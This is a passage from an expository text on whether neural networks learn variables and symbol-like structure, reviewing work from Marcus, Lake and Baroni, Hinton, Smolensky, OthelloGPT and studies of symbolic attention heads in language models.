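The psychologist Gary Marcus made a narrower case, against networks that lack variables. A variable is a placeholder that any item can fill, like x in y = x + 2. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argues that people's minds perform operations over variables, and that many popular networks don't.

One of his examples is copying binary numbers. Suppose a network has one input unit and one output unit for each of four digits, with hidden units between them. It trains only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so it learns to copy numbers like 0010 and 1100. A person who saw these examples would copy 1111 as 1111, but the network typically outputs 1110. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it comes from. The last input unit is always at 0 during training, so the weights leading out of it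 never change, and the last output unit learns to stay at 0. What the network learned about copying the first three digits doesn't carry over to the fourth, because each digit has its own weights.

The network's answer isn't unreasonable, because "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits every training example as well as "copy the number" does. People strongly prefer the second rule. A designer can build in the same preference by making the network apply one set of weights to every digit, as a convolutional network applies one filter at every position in an image. Marcus accepts that networks can implement variables, but he objects to networks that don't.

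*Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus et al., 1999) presents evidence that people have this ability very early. The researchers played two minutes of synthetic speech to 16 infants. Half heard "sentences" with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and the other half heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". Then all of them heard sentences of both patterns made of new syllables, like "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while the researchers measured how long each infant looked towards a light flashing beside the loudspeaker. On average, the infants looked for 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar, and 15 of the 16 looked longer when it was unfamiliar.

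Because the test syllables were new, the infants couldn't have relied on which syllable usually follows which. A second experiment ruled out a simpler explanation based on sequences of speech sounds, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. The third experiment used AAB and ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so noticing a repetition wasn't enough to tell them apart. All 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. A simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward, failed to distinguish the patterns. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules that relate variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third", in addition to tracking statistics.

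Dozens of later studies reported similar effects, but two large replications did not. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) tested 96 infants in four laboratories with the original recordings and method, and found no difference in looking time. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. It found strong statistical evidence against an effect, and 30 of its 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning.

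These replications leave the 1999 experiment as poor evidence that seven-month-olds learn such rules. They don't prove that infants can't, since an infant might learn a pattern and still look equally long at both kinds of sentence. Marcus's argument about networks doesn't depend on the infant result, because adults can fill in "wo fe ..." once they know the pattern is ABA. But the experiment no longer supports the idea that children have this ability before they have had much experience of language. If people acquire it through experience, a network might too.

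The argument requires a computation that treats every filler of a slot the same way, which is abstraction in the role sense. It would not affect the argument if an experimenter could not find the slot in an infant's brain or in a network.

### Similar values or shared programs

The AI researcher François Chollet draws a related distinction between two ways of seeing that things are alike. In the 2025 edition of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he calls them value-centric and program-centric abstraction.

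Value-centric abstraction means comparing things by how close they are on a continuous scale. Someone who finds many beetles in the garden can group the similar ones and form a typical example, or prototype, of each group. They can then predict whether a new beetle will bite by comparing it with only a few prototypes. Program-centric abstraction means looking for an exact match in structure. A programmer who notices that two pieces of code follow the same steps can write a single function that does both jobs, even if the two look different on the page. Value-centric abstraction usually needs many examples and gives approximate results, while program-centric abstraction can work from as few as two examples.

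Chollet thinks deep learning is very good at the first kind and has almost no ability to produce the second. In his example, a network that learns to sort lists of five numbers needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and must be retrained to sort lists of ten, while a sorting program takes a few lines and works on lists of any length. But for recognising handwritten digits, thousands of lines of hand-coded rules might do worse than a small network. He adds that the two kinds lie on a spectrum, because continuous functions and discrete programs can imitate each other to some extent. So the distinction can't by itself prove that a network is incapable of reasoning. It is mostly about which method needs less data and generalises further.

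He now divides intelligence into acquiring abstractions and recombining them on the spot to deal with something new. He thinks classic deep learning acquires abstractions inefficiently and can't recombine them on the spot at all. He makes an exception for systems that search for a solution or adjust their own weights while working on a problem, which became prominent in 2024. He credits one of them, OpenAI's o3, with signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", though at far too high a cost. As the next step, he proposes program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. Because the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, a neural network would suggest where to search. The system would also keep useful pieces of code in a library for later problems.

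Some of the chapter's broad claims describe models up to early 2025 and are now out of date. One is that language models cannot compose functions at all. Current models write long programs in which functions call one another.

Chollet's proposal comes closer than the older arguments to requiring legible parts, because a person can read the programs in a library. But this legibility is a by-product. He wants components that are exact, reusable and easy to learn, and a library with those properties would serve just as well if no human could follow it.

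### The SCAN test

For thirty years the argument about systematic thought was hard to settle by experiment, because natural language is too messy for researchers to know exactly what a network has and hasn't seen. Lake and Baroni (2017) addressed this problem in *Generalization without Systematicity* with a small artificial language called SCAN. It has 13 words, and its grammar produces 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times.

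They tested recurrent networks, which were then the standard choice for translation. One network read the command word by word and compressed it into a vector, and another turned the vector into actions. The researchers tried 180 versions that differed in size and design, and trained nearly all of them five times for each experiment. They kept different commands out of training in each experiment.

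| Commands kept for the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need 24 or more actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The first result shows that the networks hadn't just memorised commands, since one of them still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the language. The last result matters most for the classical argument. The networks had seen "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and had seen "jump" by itself thousands of times, but they couldn't carry out "jump twice".

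The networks did better on "turn left" because its action also occurs in other commands. For example, "walk left" means turning left and then walking. The training data therefore included that action in many different places, whereas the action JUMP only appeared alone. Even the networks tested on "turn left" made errors that no person would make. One correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

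Lake and Baroni also compared the vectors a network produced for commands. The closest command to "run" was "look", with a cosine of 0.73. The closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. So the network had not put "jump" in the same category as the other verbs, and had no basis for applying "twice" to it. Adding combinations with "jump" to the training set gradually raised accuracy on the rest, to 38.3% with eight combinations and 88.4% with 32. A system with the rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x again" would not have needed these extra examples.

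Not everybody accepted SCAN as a fair test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that it doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) observed that the networks had learned a bias present in their training data, where "jump" never combines with other words. This is the same problem as the even numbers, because more than one rule fits the data and the network learns a different one than a person would. The same paper described a recurrent network that handles syntax and meaning separately and does much better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also improved on the recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

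These improvements came from changing the network's design, which a classicist would expect to be necessary. But Lake and Baroni had also suggested keeping the design and training the network in many small environments with similar rules, so that it would learn how to learn them.

### Training a network to be systematic

Lake and Baroni applied this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They first tested 25 people on an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times". After seeing 14 examples, people gave the correct circles for new phrases about 81% of the time.

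The network was an ordinary transformer, with no special machinery for symbols or variables. In each training episode it received a few worked examples from a newly generated language and had to answer new phrases in that language. Word meanings changed between episodes, so memorising what "dax" meant in one did not help in the next. To reduce its error, the network had to infer the meanings from that episode's examples and combine them. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, where it scored about 82%. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, but this similarity is less impressive than it looks because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in the training answers.

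The same method was used on SCAN, with the meanings of words shuffled between episodes. The network made almost no errors on the "jump" test but got everything wrong on the test with longer sequences.

A classicist can reply that the training supplied the structure. The researchers generated the practice languages from symbolic grammars and rewarded the network for combining parts correctly over many episodes. The network learned to put new words into familiar kinds of phrase because it had practised doing so, and it failed on longer sequences because the training didn't include them. People generalise to both new words and longer sequences without specially designed exercises.

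The reply is right that nothing about a transformer guarantees systematic behaviour, and the failure on longer sequences shows how narrow the acquired skill can be. But Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that would make a network systematic, and said that a classical design was the only one known. Training of this kind is another, at least for some rules. People don't start from nothing either, since they have had evolution and years of hearing a language in which new words fit old patterns. The 2023 experiment doesn't show whether the transformer developed something like variables, and finding out would require studying its activations. Lake and Baroni wrote the grammars of the practice languages, but they didn't assign meanings to the hidden units.

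## The case that a distributed learned function is enough

Many researchers think that intelligence in general could arise as systematicity did in Lake and Baroni's transformer, through training and without designed symbols. On their view, intelligence depends on the function a system computes and how readily it learns new ones. They think such a function is best stored across many units, none of which needs a meaning of its own. People can describe the result afterwards with concepts and rules, but never quite accurately.

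On this view, networks can have abstractions in most senses of the word, including tolerance, summaries and transfer, but a generally intelligent system need not keep them in parts with definite meanings.

### Codes spread over many units

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compares two ways for a network to represent things. A localist code gives each thing its own unit, while a distributed code represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns.

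With n units that are either on or off, a localist code can represent n things, one at a time, while a distributed code can use up to 2ⁿ patterns. For 20 units, that is 20 things in a localist code and 1,048,576 in a distributed one. But a distributed code must leave most of its patterns unused to withstand damage, because if every pattern represented something, a single faulty unit would turn the pattern for one thing into the pattern for another.

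Hinton and colleagues tested how damage affects a network with 30 input units for letters, 20 hidden units and 30 output units for features of meaning. It learned 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings, and got 99.9% of its answers right. The network had enough hidden units for a localist code, with one unit per word, but removing a unit would then have wiped out a word. In the distributed network, removing any one hidden unit typically made the answers for several words slightly less reliable. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it gave exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare this to a reading disorder called deep dyslexia, in which a person might see "peach" and say "apricot".

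They then added random noise to the weights, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them, and it also improved on words left out of the retraining. Every weight helped store every word, so correcting the weights for some words also corrected them for the rest.

Distributed codes also generalise, because similar things have overlapping patterns. Hinton and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it more likely that gorillas do. Suppose each ape has ten active units, of which five are common to all apes and five are its own, and each unit has a weight, initially zero, leading to an output for "likes onions". Training on chimpanzees adds 0.1 to each of their ten weights, which raises their total to 1 and the gorillas' total to 0.5, although no example mentioned gorillas.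 If the network then learns that gibbons don't like onions, it can bring their total from 0.5 to 0 by subtracting 0.05 from each of their ten weights. This lowers the gorillas' total to 0.25. Learning that orangutans don't like onions either lowers it to 0.125, while the chimpanzees' total is still 0.625. The network now represents liking onions as mostly peculiar to chimpanzees. In a localist network, the chimpanzee unit's weights have no effect on gorillas, so the designer needs some extra mechanism to link the two.

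Units that each respond to a broad range of inputs can together form a precise code. Suppose each unit responds to any object within a zone of radius r in a space of k properties. The code changes whenever an object enters or leaves a unit's zone, and larger zones mean more boundaries to cross. Hinton and colleagues calculate that the precision of n such units is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. For an edge with six properties, such as its position and orientation in three dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times more precise. The method fails when many objects are present at once, because their patterns merge.

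This is a serious limitation for thoughts with several parts. If "chimpanzee" and "onion" are patterns over the same units, a network can't easily represent both at once. Hinton and colleagues suggest using one group of units for whoever does the liking and another for what is liked. In their words, "What is localized is the role." They also present distributed codes as a way of implementing schemes such as semantic networks, rather than an alternative to them. So in the original case for distributed codes, they give up one unit per concept but keep separate groups of units for roles, which is much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn would demand two years later.

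### Grandmother cells

Neuroscientists call the neuron in an extreme localist code a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to a person's grandmother, however she appears, and to nothing else. The term began as a joke in the 1960s, and most neuroscientists have used it for a theory they reject.

The idea became more respectable in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One neuron responded to many different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of other people. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that results like these fit localist theories better than most researchers had assumed.

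Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected that reading on statistical grounds. They had recorded from a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons and shown each patient only about a hundred pictures. If just one neuron in the brain responded to Aniston, they would almost certainly have missed it, so there are probably many such neurons. Each of them probably also responds to things the patient didn't see in the experiment. The Aniston neuron later turned out to respond to one of her co-stars too. This kind of code is sparse, meaning that only a small fraction of neurons respond to any one thing, but it is still distributed.

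Recordings can show that a neuron is selective, but not whether the brain needs it to be. Researchers can test whether an artificial network needs selective units by changing how selective its units become.

### Making units more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers need units that respond mainly to one class, such as cats. Earlier researchers had mostly removed units from trained networks, with conflicting results. Removal is a poor test because another unit may do the same job, and because the rest of the network was trained with the removed unit in place. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed how the networks were trained.

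They measured each unit's selectivity as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 2/4 = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. The researchers then added a term to the training error that either penalised or rewarded average selectivity. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each one stands for a class.

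Penalising selectivity did little harm. Without the penalty, ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on a set of small photographs, reached an accuracy of 51.6% with an average selectivity of 0.35. A moderate penalty reduced selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. A second network, trained on an easier set of pictures, lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell almost to zero.

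Rewarding selectivity was harmful at every strength Leavitt and Morcos tried. Even the smallest reward made ResNet18 significantly less accurate, and the largest reduced its accuracy to about 25%.

The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, so that a mixture responded to cats although no single unit did. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for the mixtures with the highest selectivity. These too became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. So the penalty reduced selectivity in most of the network, but in those two layers the selectivity may only have moved from single units to mixtures.

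This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need a grandmother cell for each class. It is weaker evidence against legible parts in general, because a unit can have a clear meaning without being selective for a class. A unit that detects fur would respond to cats, dogs and bears, so it would have low class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos also caution that they tested only convolutional networks on image classification. That task doesn't obviously require the structured thought that classicists care about.

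### Symbols as approximations

If no single unit stands for a concept, a theory written in terms of concepts may leave something out. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) made this the central claim of his "subsymbolic paradigm".

Smolensky distinguishes following rules consciously from using intuition. A physics student applies written rules one at a time, while an expert often just sees the answer. The classical explanation is that the expert applies similar rules unconsciously. Smolensky proposes that intuition works differently:

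- The state of the intuitive system is a vector of activations, which changes according to numerical equations.
- A concept that a person could name corresponds to a complicated pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.
- A complete and precise account of the system is generally possible only in terms of the units. Any account in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or inexact.

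Smolensky compares symbolic theories to classical mechanics and networks to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the paths of planets very well but is an approximation, and physicists can explain when it works and why. He wanted a theory of networks to explain when rules and symbols work and why.

One of his examples is how children learn the past tense. Young children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". This is puzzling if the child has stored the rule "the past tense of *go* is *went*". In a network, the weights that produce "went" are also used for the child's other words. At first the child knows few verbs, and many of them are irregular. As the child learns more regular verbs, the weights increasingly favour "-ed", and the network needs more practice before it produces "went" again. "Add -ed, except to irregular verbs" is then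 a good description of the child's speech, but no part of the network stores that rule.

People can also follow explicit rules, which Smolensky explains as a skill that a network acquires along with language. The network stores a sentence such as "if this happens, do that" as a pattern, recalls it when the condition occurs, and carries out the instruction. With practice, the weights change so that the network produces the right action without recalling the sentence.

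Smolensky rejects the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs. He concedes that if symbolic programs gave an exact and complete account of such networks, it would be "a genuine defeat" for his approach. Ordinary computers can simulate networks, but this doesn't count against his view, because the symbols in those simulations stand for weights and activations, not concepts.

The thesis depends on how good the approximation is. If a set of rules predicted a network's behaviour in all but one case in a million, a classicist could fairly say the rules explained it. Smolensky didn't offer a general way to measure this, and he thought a proper test of his approach was at least a decade away. Many people who study trained networks today expect the opposite of his thesis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability, the search for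 the features and algorithms inside networks, as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand.

### What universal approximation proves

In 1988 Smolensky still thought it far from clear that networks were powerful enough for high-level thought. A different result is often taken to settle the matter. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had already written in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a large enough set of hidden units, with the right connections, can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. Mathematicians proved precise versions of this claim around 1989, known as universal approximation theorems. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and any error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network g with one hidden layer such that

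|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the range.

For example, ten ReLU units are enough to approximate x² between 0 and 1:

g(x) = 0.1·max(0, x) + 0.2·[max(0, x − 0.1) + max(0, x − 0.2) + … + max(0, x − 0.9)]

Each unit makes the line steeper from a certain point onwards, so the graph of g consists of ten straight pieces that join eleven points on the curve. The error is at most 0.0025, and doubling the number of pieces would cut that maximum to a quarter.

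The example also shows the limits of the theorem's guarantee. Outside the range from 0 to 1, the last piece continues in a straight line, so g(2) is 2.9 when it should be 4. The network is in effect a table of eleven values joined by straight lines, and nothing in it corresponds to multiplying a number by itself. Such a table also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Eleven values for each of the 784 pixels in a small picture would require 11⁷⁸⁴ entries, and the theorem puts no limit on how many hidden units a function may need.

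The theorem also doesn't cover training. In Marcus's copying example, suitable weights exist, since the designer could connect each input digit to its own output, but training on even numbers didn't produce them. The blogger kripken (2026), who has a background in neuroscience and computer science, points out that networks can in principle carry out any algorithm if they are large enough and run in a loop, but that nobody knows whether training searches the space of all algorithms.

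Universal approximation rebuts only the objection that networks can't represent the required function. It isn't evidence for distributed codes, because it applies equally to functions that a symbolic program computes. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds good functions.

### Built-in knowledge and general learning

The best-known argument from experience is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped pioneer reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. Doing so helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. Eventually a more general method overtakes these programs by using far more computation, usually for search or learning.

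Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once designed detectors for edges and shapes by hand, but modern networks learn their own features. Sutton attributes this pattern partly to the falling cost of computation. He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so designers should build systems that can make discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered.

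A great deal of evidence supports this, including AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games to copy. But kripken also cites research showing that what AlphaZero's network computes often corresponds to human chess concepts, such as the value of the pieces or whether the queen is under threat. Sutton's argument is about what designers should build into a system, and it leaves open what the system will learn in training. A network could learn parts with clear meanings even if nobody built them in.

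Sutton's argument is also less relevant to efficiency. He asks which methods win once computation is plentiful, whereas Chollet asks how much a system can learn from a few examples. If general intelligence includes learning about as efficiently as a person does, winning at chess after millions of games is only part of it. The winning methods also have some built-in structure. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution, which is a designer's choice.

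### A network that learned Othello

The board game Othello gives both sides a specific case to argue about. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of random legal moves from 20 million games of Othello. The network saw only the names of tiles, such as C4, and was not told that there was a board or that discs had colours that could change. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games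 that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then used decoders, called probes, to look for the board state inside the network. They trained a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Its error rate was at least 20% in every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. For a probe with a hidden layer, the error rate fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer, while for the random network it stayed near 26%.

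Li and colleagues also adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. The network therefore uses the information about the board when it predicts moves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found that linear probes work well if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. The first linear probes failed because they classified discs as black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. This is a form of exclusive or, so a weighted sum can't compute it from whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

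Many people took these results to mean that the network had learned a model of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. For Othello, preserving the structure would mean that each move changes the internal board the same way it changes the real one.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis by a group that included Adam Karvonen, concluded that the network works out the board from many separate rules, each of which applies to a small part of it. One such rule might be that B4 changes hands if a player has just moved to A4, the opponent holds B4 and the player holds C4. The group didn't find a single compact procedure that applied everywhere.

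A collection of local rules can be accurate. On a standard board, a complete list of the rules for trapping discs would have 960 entries, one for each combination of playable tile, direction and length of trapped line. A network with thousands of hidden units has room for that. We should also expect the network to use shortcuts, because a program would update the board after every move, and eight layers can't perform as many as sixty updates one after another.

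The two readings are therefore about different things. The probes and interventions show that the network represents the board and uses it as a summary of the game so far. The local rules describe how the network computes that summary. The network seems to lack abstraction in the role sense, meaning a single procedure for "new disc, trapped line, end disc" that works on any tiles.

Both sides can cite this result as support. Supporters of distributed functions can say that training produced a network that almost always makes legal moves, without a designed board or a general procedure, and that the state of each tile is a direction across many units. Classicists can say that the network ended up with what a programmer would have written, 64 slots that each hold one of three values. They can also say that a patchwork of rules is what they would expect from a system without variables. The experiments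 don't show that the network needed to represent the board this way, since nobody compared it with an equally accurate network that didn't.

### Whether the mechanism is already known

Some critics think that looking for an algorithm inside a network is misguided. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that people already know how networks work, because people designed and built them. They know the arithmetic, what each network is for, and that training makes it approximate a function from inputs to outputs. Networks behave in ways that nobody can predict, but so do pendulums and databases, which experts still understand. Guest and colleagues think that calling networks mysterious mainly helps to sell AI.

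According to kripken, who quotes the full text, they add that understanding one unit should mean understanding many, since all the units do the same thing. They say people instead don't understand the data that a network has compressed and stored.

This supports part of the case for distributed functions, because it implies that no hidden meanings are left to find. But it doesn't support the claim that such a function is enough for intelligence. In the passages kripken quotes, Guest and colleagues describe networks as statistical models that can only provide correlations.

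In reply, kripken uses three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system is for, what algorithm it uses, and how its hardware or code carries that out. For a neural network, people know the first and last but usually not the middle one. Someone who wants to beat a chess program already knows that it plays chess, and may have the computer in front of them. Learning that the program looks only three moves ahead would be much more useful, because they could then set a trap that takes four. Nobody programs a neural network to look a set number of moves ahead, so researchers have to find out how far it looks.

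For the same reason, kripken doubts that understanding one unit is enough. A single unit can't compute exclusive or, but a large group of units can in principle carry out any algorithm. The data isn't the only unknown either. A larger network trained on the same chess games often plays better, so the games alone don't determine what it learns, and any method of compressing them is itself an algorithm.

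Part of this disagreement is about the word "understand", as kripken accepts. Guest and colleagues are right that ignorance of a network's algorithm isn't evidence that the network is conscious or intelligent. But knowing the equations wasn't enough to understand the Othello network. Li and colleagues had every weight and activation in 2022, and it still took further experiments to discover that the network tracks "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

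## The case that networks learn symbol-like structure for themselves

The Othello network developed 64 slots for the board during training, without anyone designing them, although it filled them using a patchwork of local rules. Some researchers think training can go further and produce variables, the placeholders that Marcus thought many networks lacked, so that nobody has to build the symbols in.

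### How a distributed code can hold variables

Hinton and colleagues had noticed that when the same units represent several things at once, the patterns for those things merge. Suppose "cat" is the vector (1, 2) and "dog" is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) for both "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat", so it records which animals are involved but not which one is chasing the other.

In 1990 Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product, which gives each role a vector as well. Let role A, the chaser, be (0.6, 0.8) and role B, the one chased, be (0.8, −0.6). To put a filler in a role, multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a small table. Then add up the tables:

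- cat in role A: [[0.6, 0.8], [1.2, 1.6]]
- dog in role B: [[2.4, −1.8], [0.8, −0.6]]
- sum: [[3, −1], [2, 1]]

Multiplying the sum by role A shows who is chasing. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which together make (1, 2), the vector for "cat". Multiplying by role B returns (3, 1), the vector for "dog". If the dog chases the cat, the table is [[2.6, 1.8], [2.2, −0.4]], so the two sentences no longer have the same representation.

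The method works because the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. A times A is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which keeps the cat, and A times B is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which removes the dog. The calculation is the same whichever animal fills the role. But no single entry in the table stands for anything. The 3 in the top left corner, for example, is 0.6 from the cat plus 2.4 from the dog. If the four entries are the activations of four units, the network has abstraction in the role sense but no legible unit.

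The tables need many units. With fillers of 1,000 numbers and roles of ten, a table needs 10,000, and putting one clause inside another multiplies that by ten. Using too few numbers for the roles causes errors. Suppose a third role, (1, 0), holds "fish", (2, 2). Role A now returns (2.2, 3.2), and the closest of the three animals is the fish, so the readout wrongly gives the fish as the chaser.

A later layer that multiplies by A responds to how the parts are arranged, as Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted processes to do. A classicist might still object that the cat is not a separate piece of the table and appears only after the multiplication. A better objection is that somebody chose these role vectors by hand, so the example shows only that a network could hold variables. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces anything similar.

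### Three kinds of attention head in a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in Llama3-70B, a language model whose weights are public. They used the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants. Each prompt contained two complete examples and the start of a third, such as "lamp river lamp", "stone apple stone", "cloud fork". The right answer is "cloud", while under the ABB rule it would be "fork". The researchers picked the words at random, so the model couldn't rely on knowing which words usually go together. It was right 95% of the time.

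Attention heads match tokens using one set of numbers and copy information using another. A head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for each token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies. Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task with three kinds of head:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, match the second "lamp" to the first. They copy the earlier word's place in the example, "first", instead of the word itself. The second "stone" gets the same label.
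2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They collect the labels from the ends of the two complete examples and predict that the next item will have the same label.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the word with that label in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "cloud".

A computer program does something similar when it uses an address to fetch whatever is stored there.

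The main evidence came from patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. To test for labels, the researchers paired the prompt above with "river lamp lamp", "apple stone stone", "fork cloud". This prompt follows the ABB rule, but its correct answer is also "cloud", and its complete examples end in the same words as before, though those words play a different role. If the copied activations carry the label "second", the first prompt should now produce "fork". That is the wrong answer to both prompts, so a patch that merely carried over the other prompt's answer could not produce it.

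Yang and colleagues measured how far each patch shifted the model's scores. If "cloud" leads "fork" by 4 points before the patch and trails it by 1 afterwards, the effect is 5 points. They found large effects in early layers at the last word of each complete example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Another patch, which kept the rule but swapped the words in the unfinished example, had its effect in later layers, where the retrieval heads should be.

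Three other kinds of evidence supported this account. The heads gave most weight to the words that the proposed mechanism required, more clearly in the second example than in the first. The abstraction and induction heads produced similar outputs for words with the same role, while the retrieval heads produced similar outputs when the words themselves were the same. Finally, when the researchers switched off heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all the heads in the model to lower the probability as much.

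The symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever came after it. Across all the model's heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score, but 0.82 with a head's contribution to "function vectors", activation patterns that earlier researchers had found to carry information about the task in a prompt.

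The variables weren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads also depended slightly on which word was involved. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. It also fits Smolensky's view that a symbolic description of a network is close but not exact.

Yang and colleagues think their result supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that this kind of reasoning needs symbol processing, but counts against the claim that the symbols have to be innate. They note, however, that a transformer already has some useful parts for this reasoning, since it compares tokens for similarity and keeps what a head matches separate from what it copies. Perhaps its designers unintentionally built in most of what was needed.

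### Why the mechanisms appear

To find out, Li and Webb trained networks from scratch for *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). Webb had also worked on the Llama study. Each prompt had one complete example in made-up words and the first two words of another. The main network was a transformer with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters.

Li and Webb measured how general a network's representation of roles was by swapping one role for the other. They averaged the activations at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words, so the difference between the two averages reflected only the rule. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activations and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which the network then gave exactly the answer the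 opposite rule requires. It should be low if the network handles each word in its own way.

| What varied | Flip rate with least variety | Flip rate with most variety |
|---|---|---|
| Different training examples, from 200 to 200,000 | near 0% | 100% |
| Vocabulary, from 50 to 10,000 words | 0% | near 100% |
| Rules, from 2 to 10, with 100 words | 5% | 95% |
| Words that fill only one role in training, from all to none | near 0% | 98% |

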